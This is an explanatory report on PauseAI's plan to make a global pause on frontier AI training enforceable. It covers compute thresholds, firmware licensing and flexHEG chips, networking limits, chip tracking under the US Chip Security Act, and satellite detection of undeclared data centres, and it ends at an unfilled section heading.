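# PauseAI's "Building the Pause Button": A Plan to Make a Global AI Pause Enforceable

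## What PauseAI proposes and why it wants the tools built first

"Building the Pause Button" is PauseAI's plan to make a worldwide halt to large-scale AI training enforceable. PauseAI is a campaign group that wants governments to stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, until developers can prove it safe. It fears that a company will build a superintelligent system, one that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it. PauseAI wants governments to start work now on the chips, records and laws they could use to stop a training run, so that the tools exist before governments decide to use them.

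According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. He now chairs its board, and Maxime Fournes is chief executive. Most of its work is protest and lobbying. Its French chapter, Pause IA, called a march through Paris for 14 November 2026 to demand an international treaty. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, gives the route as running from the American embassy to the Chinese one. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes put the group's spending at under $600,000 over three years, across more than 15 countries. PauseAI produced the Pause Button plan itself, although da Rui and Fournes say it usually leaves policy writing to organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

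One version of the plan is a PauseAI web page, *Building the Pause Button*, which the group labels a work in progress. The other is a June 2025 white paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). Both came out of the 2025 AI Safety Camp, a programme that convenes research teams. Six of the paper's eight authors list themselves as independent. The other two are PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, and the project lead, Farhan Shafiq of Think Safe AI. The paper differs from the web page in aim as well as in detail.

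### What a pause would stop

On the web page, PauseAI equates a pause with an international ban on creating superintelligent AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues mean something narrower, a temporary halt to training above a set amount of computation. The halt sets a numerical limit, whereas nobody knows how to recognise in advance the outcome that the ban forbids. The halt can serve the ban only if a superintelligent system needs more computation than the limit allows.

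The Pause Button is PauseAI's name for the combined technical, tracking and legal means of stopping large training runs. A government could have all of these in place and still let every run go ahead. PauseAI itself would use them immediately. In its policy proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty, signed by every UN member, that forbids training general AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. But PauseAI also argues for building the button to people who think a pause is premature. It acknowledges their view, replies that most experts "seem to agree" a pause may be good if development goes too fast, and points out that the button needed to impose one does not exist.

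In its policy proposal, PauseAI urges individual countries, particularly the United States, to pause right now. On the web page, it does not expect any single country to manage this, because a country that slows down would suffer the economic and geopolitical disadvantages alone while everyone shared the safety benefit. The two positions are compatible because the first is about what countries should do and the second is a prediction about what they will do. PauseAI's plan rests on the prediction, so it insists on an international agreement and on tools that would let each party check the others.

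### Counting computation

Developers train a model with a program that processes enormous quantities of text or other data and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Training a model and running it afterwards both consist of arithmetic, and compute is the processing power this arithmetic takes. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number that hardware performs per second.

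Total compute equals the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that peak they achieve in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies this formula to a small training stage. Sixteen chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ran for 10,674 seconds at 30% of peak, for a total of about 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

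Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit of comparison in this field, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so one H100 performs about 10²¹ FLOP in a month, and 10,000 of them perform about 10²⁵. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If all of it worked on one training run at the same efficiency, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten hours.

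A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule bans training or requires permission for it. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger, because testers can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Compute is easier to measure objectively, and an authority can act on it before the dangerous capability exists. They also considered memory speed and the bandwidth of the links between chips, but judged both too complicated and variable for a clear threshold.

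Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better training methods keep lowering the amount that a given capability requires. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have an expert panel regularly revise the compute threshold, using a broad set of capability tests to decide how far to move it. They leave the choice of tests to further research.

Developers can also get around a training threshold while staying under it. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to do this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including refining an existing smaller model and using more compute than is optimal to generate a finished model's answers. The same paper finds that no existing threshold regime imposes duties for running models.

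### Where a line at 10²⁵ would fall

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures from regulatory proposals as examples, without committing to either. One is 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the capacity of a cluster, and the other is 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling for a training run. Anyone who exceeds that ceiling would face "higher scrutiny", which is weaker than a ban. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the white paper's 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict limit above which training is forbidden. This reading deserves some weight because Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote the white paper and Otto Barten sits on PauseAI's board. It also matches PauseAI's policy proposal, which counts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as more powerful than GPT-4.

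The threshold has legal precedent, but not as a trigger for a ban. *Beyond Training* notes that under the EU's AI Act, training above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk and brings extra obligations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting requirement at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers passed 10²⁵ some time ago. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it, starting with GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵, and another 22 that it cannot confidently rule out. Many of these figures are estimates inferred from test scores, and in Epoch's own checks such estimates missed the true value by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list also stops at mid-2025, so 33 is best taken as a rough minimum for 2026. In April of that year, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Trends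 in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the example ceiling of 10²⁵. A ban at that level would send the leading companies back to training runs of roughly GPT-4's size, though their existing models would stay in use unless a separate rule withdrew them. Governments could choose a higher ceiling, which would be less disruptive but allow more of the progress that PauseAI fears.

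### The tools

PauseAI closes its web page with five things that governments can do:

1. Design firmware for AI chips, the built-in software that controls how a chip operates, that can enforce a pause.
2. Force chip designers to use it.
3. Set up one licensing body that issues licences to companies wanting to use AI chips and manages the cryptographic keys.
4. Map where AI chips are now, by listing the companies and data centres that hold them, and later get the owners to install the new firmware.
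5. Invest in tamper-proof hardware, such as the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, a proposed sealed module that would watch a chip and enforce agreed rules on it.

The first four would work together. A chip with the new firmware would need a valid licence to keep working at full speed, and refusing to renew licences would trigger the pause. The fifth is a longer-term investment in protection that would be harder for a determined owner to remove.

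The white paper has a broader scope. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of its mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI, and their own contribution was mainly to organize the mechanisms into three groups.

| Group | Purpose | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Build limits into hardware | Caps on FLOP; offline licensing; limits on how many chips can work together; locks on finished models |
| Traceability | Show where chips are and who uses them | Monitoring of chipmaking equipment and materials; a registry of chip production; custody records for finished chips; identity checks on cloud customers |
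| Regulatory | Give authorities the legal power to act | Export controls; production quotas |

Each mechanism then has to pass through a cycle of governance, enforcement and verification, which Al Ramiah and colleagues compare to the tax system. Governance is the tax code, which sets what people owe. Enforcement includes employers withholding tax from wages, which prevents evasion, and the government collecting unpaid tax afterwards. Verification is the audit. For cloud computing, a regulator would decide how much compute customers may rent before they have to prove who they are and what they intend to train. The cloud company would refuse to rent more than that to unverified customers, and inspectors would later compare its customer files with its usage logs. Their findings would inform changes to the rules.

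The white paper barely covers one of PauseAI's five steps, locating existing AI chips. It discusses at length how to track new chips from the factory, but for finding existing ones it only briefly mentions satellites and energy monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by the problem each addresses, and they list none from the white paper for detecting hidden capacity, meaning AI chips that enforcers don't know about. On the web page, by contrast, PauseAI asks governments to map existing chips and reviews ten ways to check compliance, from infrared imaging to whistleblowers.

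### The argument for building first

Neither version sets out its reasoning as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs:

1. Training a dangerous AI system takes large numbers of specialised chips.
2. Governments can control those chips as manufacturers produce them, and can find the ones already in use.
3. The tools for doing this take years to build.
4. States may come to need a pause, and agree on one, at short notice.

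Therefore governments should start building the tools now, including governments that do not yet want a pause.

To support the first premise, PauseAI cites GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips costing about $10,000 each, or $250 million in total. For the second, it cites the narrow supply chain, in which a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

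The third premise is true of only some of the tools. Estimates collected by Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that firmware licensing could be ready within a year and limits on chip networks sooner, while locks on finished models would take one to five years and flexHEGs would take several. Only the tools that best resist tampering need a long head start. A government content with the weaker ones could start the engineering later, but it would still have to create a licensing body and get other states to accept it.

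Da Rui and Fournes supply most of the reasoning for the fourth. They expect a pause to follow a triggering event that briefly makes politically impossible measures achievable, and they count a technical and governance framework "ready to execute" among five conditions for using that moment. Al Ramiah and colleagues take less of a position in the white paper, where they list political will and international cooperation among the assumptions they leave unresolved. They do cite a forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that forecast is right, flexHEGs will probably arrive too late for the first emergency, and the argument for urgency favours the quick, weaker tools.

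For a reader who opposes a pause today, the argument resembles the case for insurance, and it depends on whether the protection justifies the downsides. Building the tools would take money and engineering time. It would also give a licensing body the power to switch off the world's AI chips, whether or not a pause is ever justified. That downside is harder to measure, and someone who thinks governments would use the power too readily has a reason to object to building the tools at all. But waiting has a downside too, because PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, and the first premise becomes less true with each year of delay.

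## Limits built into AI chips

The quickest tool PauseAI proposes is a licensing scheme delivered by firmware update. It relies on security features that some AI chips already have. Designs that could withstand a determined state, or distinguish a banned training run from ordinary work, are much further from being ready.

### Offline licensing

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out a minimal version of offline licensing, the scheme behind PauseAI's firmware proposal:

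1. A regulator writes a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a serial number and states how much work the chip may do. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The owner loads the file onto the chip. This needs no internet connection, because the file can travel on a storage device.
3. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its firmware. It also checks that the file names this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. These checks block forged, borrowed and reused licences.
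4. The chip records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If it finds none, it stops.

Once the regulator stops signing licences, the chips run out of allowance one by one, wherever they are.

Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because every AI chip can already count them. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at one to two billion cycles per second would use that up in six to twelve days.

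The size of the allowance determines how quickly a pause takes effect. Smaller allowances run out sooner but require more licences, and the chip must keep a permanent record of each licence it has used. Petrie expects space for perhaps tens or hundreds of records. A chip with room for 60 could use one licence a month over a five-year working life. If governments agreed on a pause the day after a renewal, that chip would keep working for another month. Owners could also save up licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators require signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

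RAND, an American policy research institute, describes a scheme that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it completely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that makes customers buy a licence to unlock features of processors they already own. Intel's product is evidence that the basic idea works against customers who might cheat to save money, but a company or state determined to train a banned model would try much harder to get around the restriction.

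Al Ramiah and colleagues take the estimate of "within a year" from Petrie, who allowed three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. The estimate assumes that the chip runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer, prevents older firmware from being reinstalled and has some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 meets all three conditions, but Petrie could not tell how much of that memory was free. The year starts only when a chipmaker decides to do the work, and Petrie published the design in April 2024.

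Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of firmware licensing as low. The chip's owner can attack it physically, and Petrie accepts that this might succeed. If each chip takes expensive equipment and careful work to unlock, an attacker may manage a few but would struggle to unlock the thousands that a frontier training run needs. A flaw in the firmware would be more serious because one method could work on every chip. Petrie therefore wants independent experts to test the firmware and people who report bugs to be rewarded.

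### One large run or many small jobs

A licence that covers a month of ordinary work has to allow an H100 about 10²¹ FLOP. Even if nobody could forge these licences, ten thousand H100s could together reach the white paper's example ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP without any of them exceeding its allowance.

Smaller allowances do little to help. If the regulator cut them to a tenth, ordinary users would lose 27 of every 30 days of work, while a developer with 100,000 chips could still reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

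A meter on one chip gives the same reading whether that chip is helping to train a giant model or running a small one by itself. To stop the training without stopping the small model, a regulator has to know which chips are working together, and on what. Petrie would let regulators ask for the chip's owner, location and purpose in the licence application, and check the answers through unannounced inspections. Without reliable answers, the regulator can stop a large training run only by shutting down the whole data centre, including the chips that serve finished models to customers. Governments might accept that for a few days in an emergency, but a pause of several years would need a more selective method.

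The most direct limit is a FLOP cap, under which a chip counts its calculations and halts at a fixed ceiling. Ansari, summarising RAND's work, says the H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory use and traffic between chips. But Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering an owner who wants to cheat. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on each chip also has the same gap as a licence, because a developer can divide a large run into parts that each stay below it. To close the gap, the count has to follow the model from chip to chip.

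### FlexHEGs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could do this, called a flexHEG. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that passes in or out. A sealed enclosure protects both the chip and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign statements about its work that others can trust.

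The guarantee processor would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. The next chip would add its own computation and pass on the new total. If two groups of 5,000 chips trained a model together for a month, each group would perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the example ceiling. When the groups combined their results, the receipts would add up to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the guarantee processors could halt the run. The receipts would count all computation since the random numbers from which training began, so interrupting a run and resuming it elsewhere would not reset the count. The total would be complete only if every chip involved issued receipts.

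A developer could use the same records to prove that training a model took less than an agreed amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. This matters for a treaty between rivals, who would be reluctant to show each other how they train their models. The parties could also change the rules through firmware updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless its owner installs an update about every three months.

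A flexHEG would normally enforce a limit by blocking the computation. On its web page, PauseAI describes flexHEGs as chips that can be programmed to self-destruct under certain conditions, which is misleading about the 2025 design. In that design, permanent damage is an optional response to tampering, and the designers keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

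Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible. They attribute the several years of development to reaching a high standard of physical security and working out the verification methods. The guarantee processor has to be fast enough to check the work of a very fast chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that it needs a dependable clock and a secure source of random numbers, and covers the engineering of both.

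The enclosure may be the harder part. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that much of the research on tamper protection concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so an enclosure has to release heat without giving an attacker a way in. It must also produce very few false alarms. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years, a cluster with 10,000 enclosures would have almost three a day, and each could interrupt training.

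Similar hardware could support model locking, which encrypts a finished model so that it runs only on approved chips until an oversight body releases a key. This controls the model's release and makes theft less useful. The developer can still train the model and use it internally, so locking is not a substitute for a pause.

### Off-switches spread across the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip itself, instead of relying on a sealed box with a single boundary to defend. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and performs it only while the block has a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To top it up, the block generates a random number, and the regulator returns a signed licence valid only for that number.

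An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks appear to take up little of the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is a tight limit, because experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that protection against subtler attacks takes a lot of extra circuitry.

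Petrie's blocks would make a licence much harder to evade, but they would not help the regulator find out which chips are working together. Chipmakers would also have to design the blocks into their chips, so the blocks could protect only future generations.

### Limits on networking

Another way to restrict large runs is to limit the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training one model usually exchange results constantly over very fast links. Under a fixed-set rule, chips in an approved group could communicate with each other at full speed, but only slowly with chips outside it. Ansari cites one proposal, prompted by a request for comment from the US export-control agency, that would keep outside links below one gigabyte per second.

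Networking limits would address the grouping problem directly, and inspectors could begin with cables and network equipment. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of these limits as medium. They expect limits inside the chip to be more robust but to take several years to develop.

They also doubt that a networking limit would stay effective. In distributed training, separate groups of chips train one model together. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind cut the bandwidth this requires by about a hundredfold, with comparable results. A networking limit would have to be roughly a hundred times stricter to have the same effect, and a strict enough limit would obstruct scientific computing that also needs fast links. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit could stop frontier training and still permit that work.

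Distributed training has become a bigger problem since the white paper. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation of current methods that developers could exceed existing training thresholds without a large data centre. Rahman recommends countermeasures including chip tracking and whistleblowing. This result strengthens Al Ramiah and colleagues' advice to use networking limits only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total compute.

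O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to affect licensing less than it affects limits on clusters. A chip needs its licence wherever it is, so a regulator could still stop everything by refusing all renewals. But distributed training would make it harder to allow ordinary work while blocking large runs, because the chips in a run might be spread across several buildings or countries.

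### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the policy and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026 and sorted its proposals into 20 mechanisms. Each received a rating on a four-point scale:

- *Currently deployable* means that working prototypes or production systems exist.
- *Near-term* mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research.
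- *Requires R&D* means that a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype.
- *Speculative* mechanisms are concepts without a clear route to implementation.

| Mechanism | Tamper resistance (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Readiness in April 2026 (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Low in firmware | Near-term if it builds on existing chip security; requires R&D to resist states |
| FLOP caps | High | Requires R&D |
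| FlexHEGs | High | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Not rated | Requires R&D |
| Networking limits | Medium | Near-term for limits outside the chip; speculative inside it |

The deployable mechanisms are mostly administrative, such as physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records and export controls. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including compute meters and enforcement built into chips, are among the least mature. Ansari relied on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so the review could have missed progress inside a chipmaker. Its rating for licensing still fits Petrie's estimate that a basic version needs ordinary engineering, while one that could withstand attack by a state needs research.

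Ansari says on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. These figures come from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They add up to five and a half to eight years, so if chipmakers began in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. PauseAI's third premise is therefore well supported for the stronger mechanisms. Ansari adds that governments have a way to require the hardware because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, and that this concentration may weaken over a similar period.

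Governments could shorten the wait by accepting imperfect protection. As a next step, CNAS (2024) recommends chips that permanently show any attempt at tampering, and says these may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Ansari favours the same standard, modelled on nuclear inspections. Even a state with excellent laboratories would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and inspectors might find the traces. This approach works only between countries that admit inspectors. A state could also still compromise chips during design or manufacture, which Ansari considers the more serious threat.

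### Chips already sold

Limits built into new chips would not affect the chips already in data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity will stay outside any hardware controls for a substantial transition period, then shrink as a share of the total. That decline may not be enough. If the world had ten million H100-class chips and 99% of them complied, the remaining 100,000 could still perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

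This gives firmware licensing an advantage over the more secure designs, because it could be installed on some existing chips. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install the update or, failing that, make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. Governments would first need to know who owns the chips. Petrie and colleagues also recommend research into seals and cameras that would reveal tampering with chips already in use. O'Gara and colleagues consider such retrofits especially valuable because the number of chips without any mechanism grows with each year of delay.

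Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, moved towards some of this technology in 2026, for other purposes. In September it introduced Sentry, a monitor that runs on a separate processor and can stop a misbehaving AI agent within milliseconds, Lacsina reports in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. Sentry runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4, a programmable network processor similar to the customised network controller that Petrie and colleagues had proposed as an early guarantee processor. But Sentry limits what an agent may access, whereas a flexHEG would count the compute used for a model and could enforce rules set by several governments.

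On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It is used for export control and does not limit how much a chip computes.

The next day, the Thai news outlet Post Today reported in *NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (2026) that Nvidia was also preparing to develop a system for shutting chips down remotely. If so, the company would be working on something close to a pause mechanism. An owner could avoid a shutdown command by keeping the chip offline, but this wouldn't work with offline licensing, because a licensed chip stops when no new licence arrives.

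## Tracking new chips and finding hidden ones

Regulators can license or inspect only the chips they know about. Tracking new chips is manageable because a few factories produce nearly all of them. Finding chips already in use is harder, especially if a small data centre is enough to break the rules.

### Narrow points in the supply chain

Some steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on one company or a handful. A lithography machine prints the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML builds EUV machines. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the very fast memory these chips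 need, called high-bandwidth memory.

The white paper's measures would use this concentration. A chip registry would record each chip's owner and location from manufacture onwards, and inspectors could compare the registry with the packaging plants' output. A production quota would limit that output. Export controls would keep chips and chipmaking machines from buyers outside the agreement.

None of these would stop someone from renting a registered chip over the internet. The white paper proposes identity checks on cloud customers to address this. The US government has also begun to regulate remote use. Nvidia plans to apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules to servers worldwide, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

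Koopmanschap and Barten expect that controls on new chips would be technically sufficient today. Governments could halt production at any factory whose output inspectors could not track, and a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret. They did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles.

PauseAI points out that ASML's EUV machines already have remote kill-switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan, and concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". This goes too far, because switching off the machines would stop the supply of new chips, but the millions already in data centres could still be used to train models.

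### China's own chips

PauseAI's web page contradicts itself about who can make modern AI chips, which it defines as those made with a 7-nanometre process or better. (The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and smaller means newer.) The page names TSMC and Samsung as the only manufacturers able to make them, but then describes the Chinese company SMIC as making 7-nanometre AI chips and cites a June 2024 report that SMIC can reach 5 nanometres. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and a large share of the chips are faulty. Its lack of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines therefore limits how many good chips it can make, but does not prevent it from making them.

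According to the same page, export controls now also restrict SMIC's purchases of DUV machines. Much trade is still allowed, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would further restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentioned reports that China aimed to triple its production of AI chips the following year. It described Chinese chips as still far behind American ones in quality and scale. But a pause that relied on Western suppliers would miss China's growing chip industry, and inspectors would need Beijing's consent to count the chips made in Chinese factories.

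### Checking where a chip is

A registry can go out of date as soon as someone moves a chip. Location verification can check the registry from a distance. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the round trip was at most about 200 km, so the chip is within about 100 km of the server. The chip is usually closer than that, because cables do not run straight and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

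An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make a distant chip look close unless the signal travels faster. A radio link could carry the signal at nearly the speed of light in air, which would raise the limit to 150 km. To fake a location on another continent, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device near the server. GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

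Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre in Washington, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company is not in Shanghai, but not which building it is in.

The cost looks small. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and take as little as six months, according to Transformer. The scheme would also need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with H100s used rented Google servers, so some of this equipment may already exist.

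An offline chip cannot respond, so the regulator would know that it was missing but not where it had gone. Combining the check with offline licensing would help, because the regulator could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that stopped responding.

### The Chip Security Act

The nearest real test of chip tracking is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It was designed to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China, not to pause AI, but anyone enforcing a pause would face the same smugglers. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that some shipments contain 10,000 chips. That many H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the white paper's example ceiling, in about a month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but Faisal reports that he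 acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

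Foster wants the bill to pass, so this account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's own product makes it more believable. Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud firms abroad to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that uses signal delays to infer whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers about 100,000 chips, roughly half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

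Even if the Act passes, it might not test this technology on a large scale. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signal timing and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an inspection they expected. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill.

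A bigger limitation for a pause is that the requirement covers only chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. It would not apply to chips that stay in American data centres, and a global pause would have to stop training runs there too.

By 4 December the Act looked likely to become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, confirms that Scott supported the chip measures. Congressional leaders had not yet released the bill's text, so the Act's inclusion was unconfirmed.

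### Chips that nobody has declared

The most direct test of whether governments could find existing chips is Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 study. They divide enforcement into three problems:

- stopping chips under monitoring from being used to break the agreement
- bringing all new chips under monitoring
- finding existing chips that are outside it

They expect the first two to remain solvable as the compute threshold falls, and the third to become unworkable first. As a co-author of the white paper, Koopmanschap had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness in the plan. However, if governments track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts.

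The study uses Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is high, because a million H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours.

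Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. The facilities Epoch has identified house only 15% of the chips, although Epoch looked only for large sites it could verify from public sources.

PauseAI's web page takes its ten methods for finding hidden chips from a 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues. Satellite images, energy use, customs data and financial records can point to a suspicious site, and whistleblowers can report one. Customs data would reveal little about a country that makes its own chips. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers can give firmer evidence, but the host country has to agree to them. The other two methods are location tracking and automatic reports from the chips, which an owner might defeat by altering the firmware.

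### What satellites can find

Satellites are a good first filter because they work without the target country's cooperation. A large data centre can be identified by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers stand out beside a building that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

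At a tenth of that size, the site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

That figure depends on a single analysis of public data, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show the exact size at which detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or the secret methods of intelligence agencies, might reveal smaller sites.

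Electricity records could help find hidden chips, but utilities would have to cooperate and there would be many false leads. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and so do some smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An owner who generates power on site would not appear in the records.

The estimate of 10,000 H100-equivalents also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten studied deliberate concealment only briefly. They say it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. This is a serious gap in the evidence because the states with the strongest reasons to cheat would also have the most resources to hide sites.

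### How low the limit can go

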